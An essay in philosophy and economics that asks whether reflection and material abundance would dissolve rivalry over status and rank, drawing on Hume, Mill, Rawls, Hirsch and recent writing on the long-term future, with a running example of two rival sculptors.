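# Whether a future without rivalry would be poorer: scarcity, status and idealised values

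## The question, and the argument set out in steps

People compete for goods, rank and recognition, and much of that competition exists because these things are scarce, meaning there isn't enough for everyone who wants them. Philosophers have long wondered what human life would be like if scarcity ended. The question has come up again in recent writing on the long-term future, because some writers expect automation to make humanity richer by factors that are hard to picture. Part of the question concerns rivalry, a relation in which each party wants something that the other's success would deny them. If rivalry faded in such a future, would anything worth having be lost with it?

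Suppose two sculptors, Ana and Ben, live in a town with a single large workshop, which only one of them can rent at a time. The town also awards prize money to one sculptor each year. Each wants to be the better sculptor, and each works harder because of the other. When Ben finishes a piece that is better than anything Ana has made, she is back at work by six the next morning.

Suppose that workshops and money become unlimited. Ana and Ben no longer have to quarrel over the workshop, since each can have one. The prize money stops mattering too, which leaves only the announcement of who won. The wish to be the better sculptor seems unaffected, because they can't each be better than the other, however many workshops there are. It is harder to say what would happen to the early mornings, which may have depended on the money more than Ana thinks, or hardly at all.

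Suppose next that both sculptors think the matter over with good information and plenty of time. Does Ana still want to be better than Ben? She might find that she wanted all along to make very good sculpture, and compared herself with Ben only to judge how good hers was. Or she might find that she wants to beat Ben for its own sake, and is glad to have that desire.

### The terms

Those two answers differ over what Ana values for its own sake. Philosophers call this final value, which *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes as being valuable "as an end". Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. The workshop has instrumental value for both sculptors. Ana has to find out whether beating Ben has final value for her or only instrumental value.

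Many writers use "intrinsic value" to mean final value, as does *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe a reason to distinguish the two. In the sense that comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties. Being better than Ben is not an internal property of Ana or of her work, since she can lose it without changing at all if Ben improves. It therefore could not have intrinsic value in this sense. But she could still value it as an end, and a defender of rivalry needs only that.

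Abundance means that everyone can have as much as they want of every good that can be produced. First place, and anything else that one person can hold only by excluding others, may still be scarce. Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), describes an extreme case in which nature supplies each person with whatever they could desire, without work and without any risk that the supply will fail. Nobody needs clothes, farms or ships, and people spend their days on music, poetry, contemplation and friendship. Hume concludes that nobody in this world would have invented property, since anyone who lost an object could take another just as good, and that without property the rules of justice would have no use. He does not discuss whether people there would still mind being ranked below others, for example as poets.

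Later in the section Hume turns to the golden age of the poets, when the rivers ran with wine and milk and people knew neither avarice nor ambition. He counts the calm in people's hearts as a greater advantage than the mild weather. The poets simply put the full rivers and the calm hearts side by side. It takes a further claim to say that the first would produce the second, and that claim is close to the opening premise of the argument below. (Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, goes a step beyond abundance to a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.)

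Idealisation means working out what a person would care about with better information, clearer thought and more time to reflect. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists many ingredients that philosophers have put into it, including vivid acquaintance with the facts, freedom from bias, and consistency. Some of his cases are not far from Ana's. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. Harriet wants a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she did not want this. Neither woman has misjudged how to get what she wants. Idealisation would change the wanting itself. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole.)

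An idealised Ana sees her situation and her own motives more clearly. She need not be kinder, and what she then feels about Ben is an open question. Hume considers kindness in a separate thought experiment, in which goods stay as scarce as they are but people care as much about everyone else's interests as about their own. He finds that property loses its use there as well.

A value-diverse future is one in which people with very different ideals each have the means and the room to live by them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, describes an example in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority make the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, the utilitarians take all the other galaxies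 within reach, and each group gets a future close to the best it could have hoped for.

The essay also gives a reason to expect that people would want such an arrangement. People with opposed worldviews now agree on the worth of health, wealth and autonomy, largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to the question of which purposes to pursue, and they will probably disagree. For example, curing diseases is good both under a theory of wellbeing that counts only pleasure and under one that counts only the satisfaction of preferences. But if people had enough power to shape a life, the best life under one theory would hardly resemble the best life under the other.

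### The charge of impoverishment

People objected to a world without contests long before anyone thought of settling other galaxies, and their usual target has been a society designed to give everyone a fair share of the good things. Farrell (2023), in *The Utopian Dilemma in the Western Political Imagination*, a study of utopian and dystopian writing from Plato onwards, calls the position behind this objection the "heroic" view. On that view, life would have no meaning or interest without the struggle for competitive distinction, and a life in which someone reliably supplies the ingredients of happiness would be beneath human dignity. People want the competition and its glory more than the prize. Utopians offer freedom from difficulty as the great benefit of their society, but on the heroic view it is the main thing wrong with utopia.

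Farrell gives some awkward evidence for this view. When people are free to amuse themselves, they divide into teams and imitate war. Their stories dwell on strife and misery, and a contented society makes a dull plot. He also cites King Lear, whose daughters tell him that he already has everything he needs and has no use for a retinue of knights. Lear answers that even beggars own something superfluous, and that a human life reduced to its needs is worth no more than an animal's.

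The utopian replies that the rich and powerful get little from most of what they own except the knowledge that others lack it, so the contest consumes a great deal of effort and produces mainly envy. Farrell takes neither side. He finds the heroic view hard to defend as ethics, because it assumes that societies must be fundamentally unequal, but he also finds it hard to dismiss as an account of human psychology.

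The utopias in Farrell's book remake their citizens through schooling, law and sometimes breeding. A value-diverse future need not do any of this. The charge against it is instead that giving every way of life its own resources removes the contests that give many lives their shape, and so leaves the future impoverished. "Impoverished" here means lacking something of value, however much people own. Nobody forbids Ana to compete, but Ben has his own workshop and his own public, perhaps a whole region settled by people who share his taste for bronze, and nothing he does takes anything away from her any more. The worry is that her early mornings will then stop, and that she will never have the career they would have added up to.

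### The dissolution argument

One answer to the charge is that reflection would dissolve the rivalry. A conflict dissolves when the parties no longer want incompatible things. If Ana wins the lease on the only workshop, or if she and Ben agree to use it in alternate months, their conflict has ended without dissolving. If Ana realises that she never cared about having more than Ben and only wanted room to work, a second workshop dissolves the conflict, and she has no reason to miss the rivalry.

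No single author states this answer in full. The version below is a reconstruction from moral philosophy, the economics of status and writing on the long-term future.

1. Rivalry exists largely because goods are scarce.
2. What a person has most reason to care about is what they would care about after idealisation.
3. Idealisation would remove concerns that exist only because goods are scarce.
4. So rivalry would not survive idealisation.
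5. A future is poorer only if it lacks something that would survive idealisation.
6. So a future without rivalry is not poorer for that.

"Goods" in (1) and (3) has to mean goods that can be produced. If first place counts as a good, (1) is close to trivial, because by definition first place is scarce and two people who both want it are rivals. That reading also doesn't help the argument, because abundance does not supply more first places. If goods are only things that can be produced, (1) is a substantial claim. It implies that most of what sets Ana against Ben can be traced, perhaps indirectly, to things like the workshop and the money.

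According to (1), rivalry exists *largely* because goods are scarce, but (3) covers concerns that exist *only* because goods are scarce. Strictly, then, (4) follows only for the part of rivalry that exists entirely because of scarcity. If some of Ana's wish to beat Ben has another source, neither the argument nor its conclusion in (6) covers that part.

Premise (2) resembles a view that Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, a thing has value in itself for a person exactly when that person, once idealised, would hold certain evaluative attitudes towards it, and it has that value *because* they would. These attitudes can be judgements, desires, commitments or plans. Having value "for" Ana means roughly that the thing gives her reasons to act. Premise (2) leaves out the "because", so it is a weaker claim. Someone who thinks that value is independent of anybody's attitudes can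 accept (2) if they also think that good enough reflection would lead Ana to recognise what is valuable.

Step (2) supports step (5). If Ana's idealised concerns show what she has most reason to care about, it is natural to use them to judge whether a future lacks anything. But moving from one person's reasons to the worth of a whole future is a further inference, and someone could accept (2) without accepting (5). A future without rivalry might still be poorer for some other reason, and the conclusion, (6), does not imply that it would be better than a future with rivalry.

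Premise (1) is empirical, and history, psychology and the economics of status all bear on it. Premises (2) and (5) are philosophical, so no survey could settle them. Premise (3) is both. It predicts what people would stop caring about, which is a matter of fact even if nobody can run the experiment, but the prediction depends on what counts as idealising a person, which is a philosophical question. Steps (4) and (6) are inferred from the rest, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute (1), (2), (3) or (5).

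Critics of (1) deny that a shortage of producible goods is the main cause of rivalry. *post scarcity is bullshit*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists status among the things that will never be abundant, along with physical space, security and energy. Its author expects the rat race to continue however rich people become. Forethought considers abundance far more likely, but allows that someone in that world, in roughly Ana's position but with more resources, might want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has.

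Ana could also reject (2) and decline to take instructions from an idealised version of herself. Forethought suspects that seeing one's idealised self as "an undesirably alien creature" is among the most common attitudes today. Carlsmith, who describes idealising subjectivism as something like his best guess, ends up thinking that a person's hypothetical selves have only as much authority as the person chooses to give them.

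Someone who rejects (3) can grant that a concern began in scarcity but deny that this counts against it. Ana, for example, may have started competing with Ben over a lease and now love the competition. Betty would give up her passion on learning where it came from, but Ana might learn the origin of hers and not care.

A defender of the heroic view would most naturally dispute (5). Suppose Ana's idealised self would be indifferent to beating Ben. Ana as she is now cares about it a great deal, and she may think that a future with nothing like their rivalry is poorer by the only measure she has. A defender of (5) will answer that people's present concerns include mistakes like Betty's, and that a world is no poorer for lacking what people wanted by mistake. The two defenders could agree on everything Ana would feel before and after reflection, and still disagree about which of those feelings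 determine whether the future is poorer.

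## Five ways a value can depend on scarcity

According to premise (1), rivalry exists largely *because* goods are scarce, but "because" can refer to several relations. Ana may want to beat Ben because the prize money once paid her rent, or because it still does. If everyone became rich tomorrow, she would lose the second motive but might keep the first.

Call a concern scarcity-shaped if it depends on scarcity in at least one of these ways:

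- Scarcity is its *origin* if the person would never have come to have it without some shortage, in their own past or in their ancestors'.
- Scarcity makes it a *means* if the person has it only because, while something is short, it helps them get something else.
- It is a *means turned into an end* if it began as a way of coping with a shortage and the person now has it for its own sake.
- Scarcity is its *occasion* if the person can act on it only where something is short or at risk.
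- Scarcity is part of its *content* if what the person wants, fully described, includes other people's not having it.

One concern can fit several of these descriptions. Ana's wish to be the better sculptor might have begun with the lease and later become an end in itself, and it has always been for something Ben can't also have.

### Origin and means

The usual evolutionary account is that people like sugar because calories were once scarce, and those who sought out sweet food left more descendants. Much of the world now has more sugar than is healthy, but people still like it. Most people with this taste have never been short of calories themselves.

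Nothing about liking sugar sets two people against each other, provided that there is enough cake. So a concern can owe its existence to scarcity without being competitive at all. The wish to outrank others may have a similar history, if high rank once meant eating first. In that case abundance by itself gives no more reason to expect the wish to disappear than to expect people to lose their sweet tooth. (Whether such an origin discredits the wish is a separate question.)

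Wanting something only as a means depends on scarcity in a different way. Suppose Ana wants the workshop only so that she can sculpt, and would be just as happy in a barn. When workshops become unlimited, she still wants one because she has to work somewhere. But she stops wanting Ben's application to fail, since she wanted that only while his success would have shut her out. The competitive part of her concern depended on scarcity, and it ends without any deep reflection, provided she believes the supply will last. If she expects workshops to run short again next year, she has the same reason as before to get in ahead of him.

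### Means that turn into ends

John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he has to explain why many people want money for its own sake. Money, he says, is in itself no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet the desire to have money can be stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires that money used to satisfy fade. Mill thinks people come to desire money directly because they associate it with the many satisfactions it has accompanied. He thinks the same is true of power and fame. These give some immediate pleasure of their own, but their strongest attraction is that they help people get the other things they want.

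Mill concludes that money has become "part of happiness" for misers. This is odd if happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, because money is neither. If he means that the miser's *pleasure in having* money is part of happiness, money again seems to be a means to happiness rather than part of it. This is a serious problem for Mill's claim that people desire nothing except happiness, but his observation about misers doesn't depend on that claim.

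Mill also approves of the process. He says "life would be a poor thing" without it, because the ends that people acquire this way last longer than the primitive pleasures, fill more of a life, and can even be more intense. This gives some unexpected support to the charge that a future without scarcity would be poorer, since much of what people now love may have started as a way of meeting some need. But the love of money, power or fame can make someone a menace to their neighbours, and Mill approves of these desires only up to the point where they do more harm than good to the general happiness. Abundance would change where that point lies, because a miser deprives nobody when everyone has plenty, though a person who loves power would still need somebody to have it over.

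In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned observations of this kind into a general theory. He argues that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, so the remaining link is "historical, not functional". For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and misses the sea more each year. A businessman who has long been financially secure ruins his health for the sake of his plans. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when nobody will pay for a better one.

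Allport also describes experiments with rats. Those that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when they were full. Others kept to a long path towards a goal for a time after they had learned an easier one. In a third experiment, the researcher put collodion, an irritant, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, these rats still cleaned their ears far more than untreated rats, although a microscope showed no irritation. The closest parallel to Ana's case is Allport's report that factory workers who speed up for a special incentive keep up the pace after the incentive has gone. If that is right, Ana's early mornings could well continue after the prize money ends.

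A cautious reader might reasonably put little weight on this evidence by itself, because Allport cites no particular study of the factory workers, and a month of ear-cleaning is a poor guide to what people would do after decades of plenty.

Mill also notes that people can keep doing something from habit after they have stopped desiring it, and he denies that being habitual makes a thing good in itself. This further weakens the animal results, because a rat that takes the longer route presumably doesn't value that route. Suppose Ana is still at work by six in the third year of abundance. If she would be relieved to sleep until nine, the early start is only a habit from when she needed the money, but if she would resist losing it, she has come to value it as an end.

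William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected to theories like Allport's. If means can become motives, the skills people have practised to perfection ought to drive them hardest, yet people rarely walk or get dressed just to exercise the skill. Allport concedes this and narrows his theory so that only an unfinished skill supplies its own motive. A learner is eager to master driving, while an experienced driver just uses the car to get somewhere. He thinks art, science and love keep motivating people because nobody ever completes them.

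On the narrower theory, Ana's devotion to sculpture should survive the end of scarcity. Her rivalry with Ben should also survive as long as each good piece he makes puts the result in doubt again. If she surpassed him for good, the rivalry would probably fade. But we can't use the theory to decide whether she should want the rivalry to survive, because Allport uses the same principle to explain how a mother who never wanted her child comes to love it and how a prisoner comes to love his shackles.

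### Virtues that need an occasion

The oldest arguments about what people would lose in a world without want concern the virtues. Hume holds that all the merit of justice comes from its usefulness. He supports this by imagining human life with one feature changed at a time, such as a world of abundance or one of unlimited kindness, and he points to partial versions of both in ordinary life. People leave air in common because it is unlimited, and where land is plentiful but water is scarce, they may own the water but not the land. Close families share almost everything. Nobody needs a promise from a loving friend, because the friend would do the favour anyway, unless it hurt him more than it helped the other person.

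Hume then considers the opposite extremes. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it. A good man who falls among ruffians must take any sword he can find. In these cases the rules of justice lapse because keeping them would no longer protect anyone. The rules are useful only between the extremes, where people favour themselves and their friends but can see the advantage of fair dealing, and where nature gives little freely but work can produce a lot. Hume holds that usefulness is the whole merit of justice, so he concludes that nothing of the virtue remains once the use has gone. Someone who thinks that justice also has merit of its own can agree that nobody in his world of plenty would need it without accepting that conclusion.

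Some critics, including Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, have objected to Hume's account. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, replies that Hume's account does not assume justice is a matter of mutual advantage. This matters for a world of abundance because, if justice were only a bargain for mutual advantage, people with nothing material to gain from one another would lose much of their reason to be just, even where their other aims still clashed.

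The phrase "circumstances of justice" comes from *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), where it means the normal conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. Some of these are facts about the world. Many people share a territory, none of them is strong enough to dominate the rest, and scarcity is moderate, so people benefit from cooperating but can't produce enough to meet every demand. Others are facts about the people. They have different plans of life, which they think deserve recognition, and they disagree about religion, philosophy and politics because their knowledge and judgement are limited. Without such circumstances, Rawls says, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life or limb.

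Rawls claims to add nothing essential to Hume, but he gives much more attention to conflicting ideals. He observes that even unselfish saints and heroes can have ideals as irreconcilable as any other interests, and he considers these conflicts the most tragic. Disputes about justice would disappear only among saints who agreed on a single ideal.

Abundance would end the scarcity without changing the ideals, which could still conflict, depending on what they require. If Ana's ideal is a life spent working in bronze and Ben's is a life spent working in marble, enough metal and stone will satisfy both. But more material won't help if Ben comes to believe that nobody anywhere should make images of the human body.

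In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what the gods do. Everyone supposes that they are active and supremely happy. But it would be absurd for them to sign contracts and return deposits, and they have no dangers to face for the sake of what is noble and no one to be generous to. Praising them for temperance would be tasteless, because they have no bad desires to resist. Once action and production are ruled out, only contemplation is left. Aristotle infers that contemplation is the most blessed activity, and that human beings are happiest in whatever most resembles it.

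Defenders of the heroic view and Aristotle start from much the same observation, that a life without need or danger has no room for heroism. The defenders conclude that such a life is beneath human dignity, and Aristotle concludes that it is the best life there is, so the observation alone can't settle which view is right. Aristotle still doesn't tell human beings to give up on courage and generosity. He thinks someone who lives among other people will choose to act virtuously and will need the resources to do so. The generous person needs money to give away, and the just person needs money to repay debts.

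So generosity requires that one person have something to spare and another lack it. There would be as little room for it if everyone were equally destitute as if everyone were equally wealthy. This makes it hard to fully accept Hume's prediction that in his world of plenty every social virtue except justice would flourish and increase tenfold. He is more convincing about friendship and good conversation, which don't depend on anyone lacking goods. Abundance also covers only goods that can be produced, so some generosity would remain. Ben could still be generous by spending an afternoon telling Ana honestly what is wrong with her latest piece.

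The claim that a virtue has lost its occasion is also ambiguous. In *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, Estlund (2016) separates the conditions in which people need rules of justice from the conditions in which the standard of justice applies. He imagines people who have long settled their conflicts by convention and have grown attached to behaving that way, whatever others do. They no longer need penalties, or even conventions. Their other aims still conflict, but they resolve the conflicts justly, so the standard applies to them and they meet it. If Ana and Ben each take the workshop in alternate months without being asked, they are being just without a lease. Estlund grants that the standard would not apply if nothing put people's interests or opinions at odds. If workshops were plentiful, it would no longer apply to how Ana and Ben share them, but it would still apply wherever else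 their interests or opinions conflict.

### Limited time

Samuel Scheffler (2013), in *Death and the Afterlife*, makes a similar claim about valuing in general. People know that their time will run out before they can do everything, so they have to decide what matters most. Scheffler thinks this pressure shapes what it is for them to value anything. A being with endless time would not face such decisions in the same way, and he doubts that its life could contain values like ours.

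One objection is that even a person with endless time couldn't be in two places at once. Ana can't be in the workshop while she is watching her daughter's first steps, and her daughter takes them only once. Scheffler could answer that much less would be at stake in most choices, since an immortal who missed one morning's work would have infinitely many others. That seems right about the work, but if Ana missed the first steps, she would never have another chance to see them. Scheffler is then left with the weaker claim that valuing requires choices between things one can't have together, and immortals would face plenty of those choices.

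Even the strong claim changes little for the question of rivalry, because Ana would still be mortal if she had a second workshop. Abundance might come with much longer lives, but a life of a thousand years still ends, and any loss Scheffler fears would come from the end of death.

### Final value under a condition

Courage could be valuable for its own sake even if it can exist only where there is danger. Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, shows why by separating whether people value a thing as an end from whether its value has its source in the thing itself. Someone might choose a beautifully enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, yet see no point in it if it couldn't be used for frying. Shelly Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value*, argues that the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable as an end because of what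 Lincoln did with it.

Applied to courage, the idea allows two readings, and they have different consequences for a world without danger:

- *If* there is danger, facing it bravely is valuable for its own sake.
- Danger *together with* someone's facing it bravely is valuable for its own sake.

A firefighter can accept the first reading and hope that there are never any more fires. If there are none, nothing has gone wrong in her view. On the second reading, a world without danger lacks something. Some mountaineers seem to think this way, since they would be annoyed to find a handrail on the ridge. The heroic view requires the second reading. Ana may hope to compete well if there has to be a contest, or she may hope that there will be a contest. She loses something she values in a world without contests only if she hopes for the contest itself.

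The two examples also differ in when the condition has to hold. The frying pan would lose its point if people gave up frying, whereas the pen's value depends on Lincoln having used it, which nothing can now change. If what Ana values is her particular history with Ben, ten years that began with a quarrel over a lease, an unlimited supply of workshops can't take that history away, though it could still prevent the next ten years from being like the last.

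### Wanting what others cannot have

Scarcity can be part of what a person wants. The plainest example is wanting to be first, and another is wanting to be the sole owner of something. Wanting sole ownership is easy to confuse with loving a rare thing. Suppose Ana owns the only cast of a bronze that she loves, and a machine makes a perfect copy for Ben. If she loved the bronze for how it looks, she has lost nothing. If the copy spoils her pleasure, part of what she wanted was that Ben shouldn't have one.

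In a third version, Ana and Ben both want the original because the sculptor's own hands finished it. Neither wants the other to go without, but they are rivals because there is only one original and no factory can make another. Hume's point about replacing lost objects doesn't hold for the original, or for the person who wants to be the only owner.

Rank stays scarce even when producible goods are abundant, so a shortage of those goods can't be what makes people rivals for rank. The shortage might still explain how people came to care about rank.

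### When scarcity removes a want

In all five kinds of dependence, scarcity helps to produce or sustain a concern. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) studies the opposite effect. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning that a person stops wanting something because they can't get it, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. He also distinguishes it from learning, because an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option becomes available again.

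Because of adaptive preferences, abundance can add to rivalry. Suppose Ben lost the lease years ago and has since persuaded himself that he prefers small clay figures. If he gets his own workshop, he may find that he wanted to make large bronzes all along, and Ana will have a serious competitor again.

They can also be mistaken for dissolution. If Ana loses to Ben every year and then announces that she never cared about winning, they no longer want incompatible things, and their conflict has ended just as the dissolution argument describes. One way to test her sincerity would be to let her win once and see whether she still didn't care.

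### What abundance does without reflection

If people competed only to get goods that can be produced, abundance would end rivalry, and the argument would hardly need premise (3). Idealisation matters for the concerns that abundance would leave in place. Premise (1) may still be true of their history, but it gives no reason to expect them to end when the shortage does.

| How the concern depends on scarcity | Example | What abundance alone does |
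|---|---|---|
| Origin | A taste for sugar | Leaves the taste, and ends any conflict over sugar |
| Means | Wanting Ben's application for the workshop to fail | Ends the concern, once Ana trusts the supply |
| Means turned into an end | A miser's love of money | Removes the original need, and may leave the love as strong as before |
| Occasion | Generosity with goods; fairness in dividing them | Leaves the disposition, with little or nothing to use it on |
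| Content | Wanting to be first, or to be the sole owner | Leaves the concern and the conflict |

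## Status and rank when material goods are plentiful

The economist Fred Hirsch thought that people would compete harder for some things as they became richer. Growth can give everyone enough food and a warm coat, but people who have these start to want a house near open country or a job in charge of others, which growth can't give everyone. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Hirsch called such things "positional goods" and used them to explain why people in rich countries went on pursuing growth although its results kept disappointing them.

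Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Sometimes the limit is physical, since nobody can produce another Old Master. Sometimes it comes from what people want, as with a status symbol, which stops being one when everybody has it. Sometimes people like a thing for its own qualities, but each extra user spoils it a little. Hirsch's example is the undiscovered tourist destination, which may be just as beautiful after the crowds arrive but no longer offers what visitors came for.

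When more people want such a good than can have it, it may get crowded, like a suburb that loses its access to the fields when builders put up another suburb beyond it. Or it may go to the highest bidder, so buyers need more money than the other bidders, not just a lot of it. For leadership jobs, employers raise the entry requirements, and applicants spend extra years in education to compete for the same number of posts. Hirsch's best-known line about this waste is "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better" (quoted in Drissen, *A Losing Game*).

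People can be rivals without caring about status. Hirsch mentions the foreshore that gives access to the sea. Two families who like the sea can be rivals for the same cove, as Ana and Ben were for the original bronze. Premise (1) doesn't cover such cases, because people can't produce a natural cove. Abundance might make this kind of rivalry less common, since a good artificial cove would satisfy some swimmers, but it wouldn't end it. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, an article about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, notes that land would stay limited even if people settled in space, and that if they didn't, housing could absorb much of their wealth, even if that wealth were enormous.

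Abundance would also change how people compete for the cove. If everyone can have as much money as they want, an auction can't decide who gets it. Tyssedal makes a similar point about education. Suppose ten people apply for three attractive jobs, and employers hire the three with the most education. If a government cut everyone's education to the level of the least educated applicant, employers would still have three attractive jobs to fill and would need another way to choose. The families who want the cove would likewise need a lottery, a queue or a committee, and if they chose a committee, they would compete to impress its members.

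### Position as a means and as an end

Philosophers now mostly use "positional good" in a different sense from Hirsch's, following a 2006 paper by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. Brighouse and Swift call a good positional if its absolute value to its holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of that good. This report uses the term in their sense from here on. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which people use to compete. A degree helps Ana's job prospects less if everyone else has two. To avoid confusion, Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's goods "fixed supply goods".

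Most such goods are only partly positional. Ana keeps what she learned for her degree, no matter how many others learn it. Brighouse suggests in *More on Positional Goods* (2004) that positional goods are more common than people recognise. The later paper counts even health among them, because healthy people have an advantage when competing for jobs.

Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, distinguishes goods like education from goods that consist in having a certain position. Education is "position-sensitive" because employers happen to hire in ways that make it useful to have more of it than others. A society could reduce this advantage by making jobs more alike or drawing lots for them, and it could also create more good jobs. Coming first in a race, however, is "position-defined". Growth cannot produce more first places in that race, and nothing would remain of the good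 if its positional aspect were removed.

Abundance would end competition for many position-sensitive goods, but not all. If nobody needed a job, people would study only what they wanted to know. But the two sides in a lawsuit would each still want the better lawyer, and people who disagree about how to govern a town would still want more influence than their opponents.

Some goods defined by position are also available to everyone. Cass's main example is status as a citizen, which depends on how a person stands in relation to other citizens but can be equal for everyone at once. Adam Smith observed that a labourer in his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because going without one suggested disgraceful poverty. Cass imagines a far richer society in which people need cashmere shirts and crocodile-leather shoes to count as somebody. If goods were abundant, everyone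 could have those too, and the shame would end unless people began to judge one another by something that cannot be manufactured.

Smith's labourer wants to avoid being below other people. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. One has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds one of 210 metres, and the first has to add another 20. No amount of growth can satisfy them both. The labourer and the billionaires can all be said to care about status, but only the billionaires would still be rivals if everyone had plenty.

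### Whether richer people compete more

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of his book, Hirsch argues that growth can never satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership. He expects people to spend more of their income and effort on these desires as their other desires are met. *The Economist* suggests that this pattern might continue if machines did all the work.

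Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998), in *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, show that this doesn't follow. In their simplest model, everyone gets satisfaction from consumption, *c*, and from status, *s*, which is a person's own consumption divided by the average:

*U* = ln *c* + ln *s*

Everyone in the model is alike, so they all consume the average amount, and their status, *s*, equals 1 however rich they are. For Ana, who consumes *c*, an extra unit of consumption adds 1/*c* to her satisfaction directly and another 1/*c* by raising her status. Both amounts shrink at the same rate as people get richer, so status always accounts for half the benefit. In a society ten times as rich, Ana has to spend ten times as much to get 1% ahead of the average, because everyone else is consuming more too.

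With a more general formula for satisfaction, the direct benefit divided by the status benefit is *c*^γ. The exponent γ is below 1, and is higher the more readily people accept consumption in place of status. If γ is positive, status matters relatively less as people get richer. If it is negative, status matters relatively more, as Hirsch expected. Finding the sign of γ requires evidence about how people behave.

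Brekke and colleagues also point out that poorer societies have had fierce contests for status. They quote the anthropologist Franz Boas, who in 1897 described the potlatch of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest. A chief would burn blankets or a canoe to show that he was greater than his rival. The rival lost influence with his tribe if he could not soon destroy as much property.

The potlatch seems to count against premise (1), because chiefs who burn blankets can't be competing for blankets. A defender of the premise might reply that the winner gained influence, which could have brought him other scarce things. The contest also depended on blankets being valuable. If every chief could have as many as he liked, burning them would prove nothing, and the potlatch in that form would probably stop. The chiefs might then look for another way to find out who was greater, depending on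 why they wanted to know.

### The arithmetic of rank

In a ranking of *n* people without ties, the ranks always add up to *n*(*n*+1)/2. For 100 people, the total is 5,050 and the average rank is 50.5, however talented or rich they are. If Ana climbs from tenth place to fourth, the six people she passes each drop one place.

Competition for rank is zero-sum in the places themselves, but Drissen argues that, contrary to what people often conclude, the winners rarely gain exactly as much value as the losers lose. If being the best sculptor is Ana's lifelong dream and Ben would merely quite like it, she gains more by winning than he loses. Drissen proposes calling such competitions "win-lose", because one person can gain only if another loses, but the two amounts can differ. Both amounts can also be small compared with what the competitors put into trying to win.

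A more speculative argument against calling status zero-sum is that some people's experiences might count for more than others', perhaps because the universe contains more simulated copies of those people. If Ana's experiences have twice the weight of Ben's, and the winner of a contest gains 10 units of wellbeing while the loser loses 10, the weighted total is 20 − 10 = +10 if Ana wins and 10 − 20 = −10 if Ben wins. Ana might add that she is probably one of the people with more weight, since by definition they have most of it. That would seem to give her an impartial reason to try to beat Ben.

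But Ben can reason the same way, and they can't each outweigh the other. They also live in the same world and constantly affect each other, so if a thousand simulated copies of Ana are beating Ben at sculpture, presumably a thousand copies of Ben are losing to her. That makes it hard to see how their weights could differ. Even if they did, the argument would show at most that one victory was better than the other. Ana and Ben would still be rivals, because one could win only if the other lost.

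### Many contests

If only one person can come first in a ranking, a natural remedy is to have many rankings. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that people tend to compare themselves with others in the same or a similar group, so having many associations in a society makes painful differences less visible. He thinks each person needs at least one community that appreciates what they do. That need is easier to meet than a need to be first, because a choir can appreciate all its members.

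Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) for people who want to imagine a utopia worth living in. In it he warns against making everyone compete "on a single flat playing field with six billion other humans". Our ancestors lived in bands of around 50, he says, but the media now show us exceptionally rich and pretty people as if they lived next door, and very few people get a chance to be the best at any speciality. He would also keep vastly superior minds off the human playing field, unless people changed so that they didn't mind being unnecessary.

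We can calculate how far more rankings would help. Suppose there are *k* rankings of the same *n* people, and each puts them in a random order that has nothing to do with the others. Ana's chance of missing first place in any one of them is 1 − 1/*n*, so her chance of coming first in at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*

For 100 people, this gives:

| Number of rankings | Chance that a given person tops at least one | Expected number of people who top none |
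|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 300 | 95% | 5 |

If 100 people competed in 100 rankings, more than a third of them would win none. The proportion is about the same in any large group with as many rankings as people. But most of the 100 who won nothing would come close, because about 95% of people would finish in the top three of at least one ranking. The arithmetic also seems to support Yudkowsky's point about small bands. In a band of 50 people with 50 specialities, each person has a 64% chance of being the best at something. Among six billion people with the same 50 specialities, the chance is about one in 120 million.

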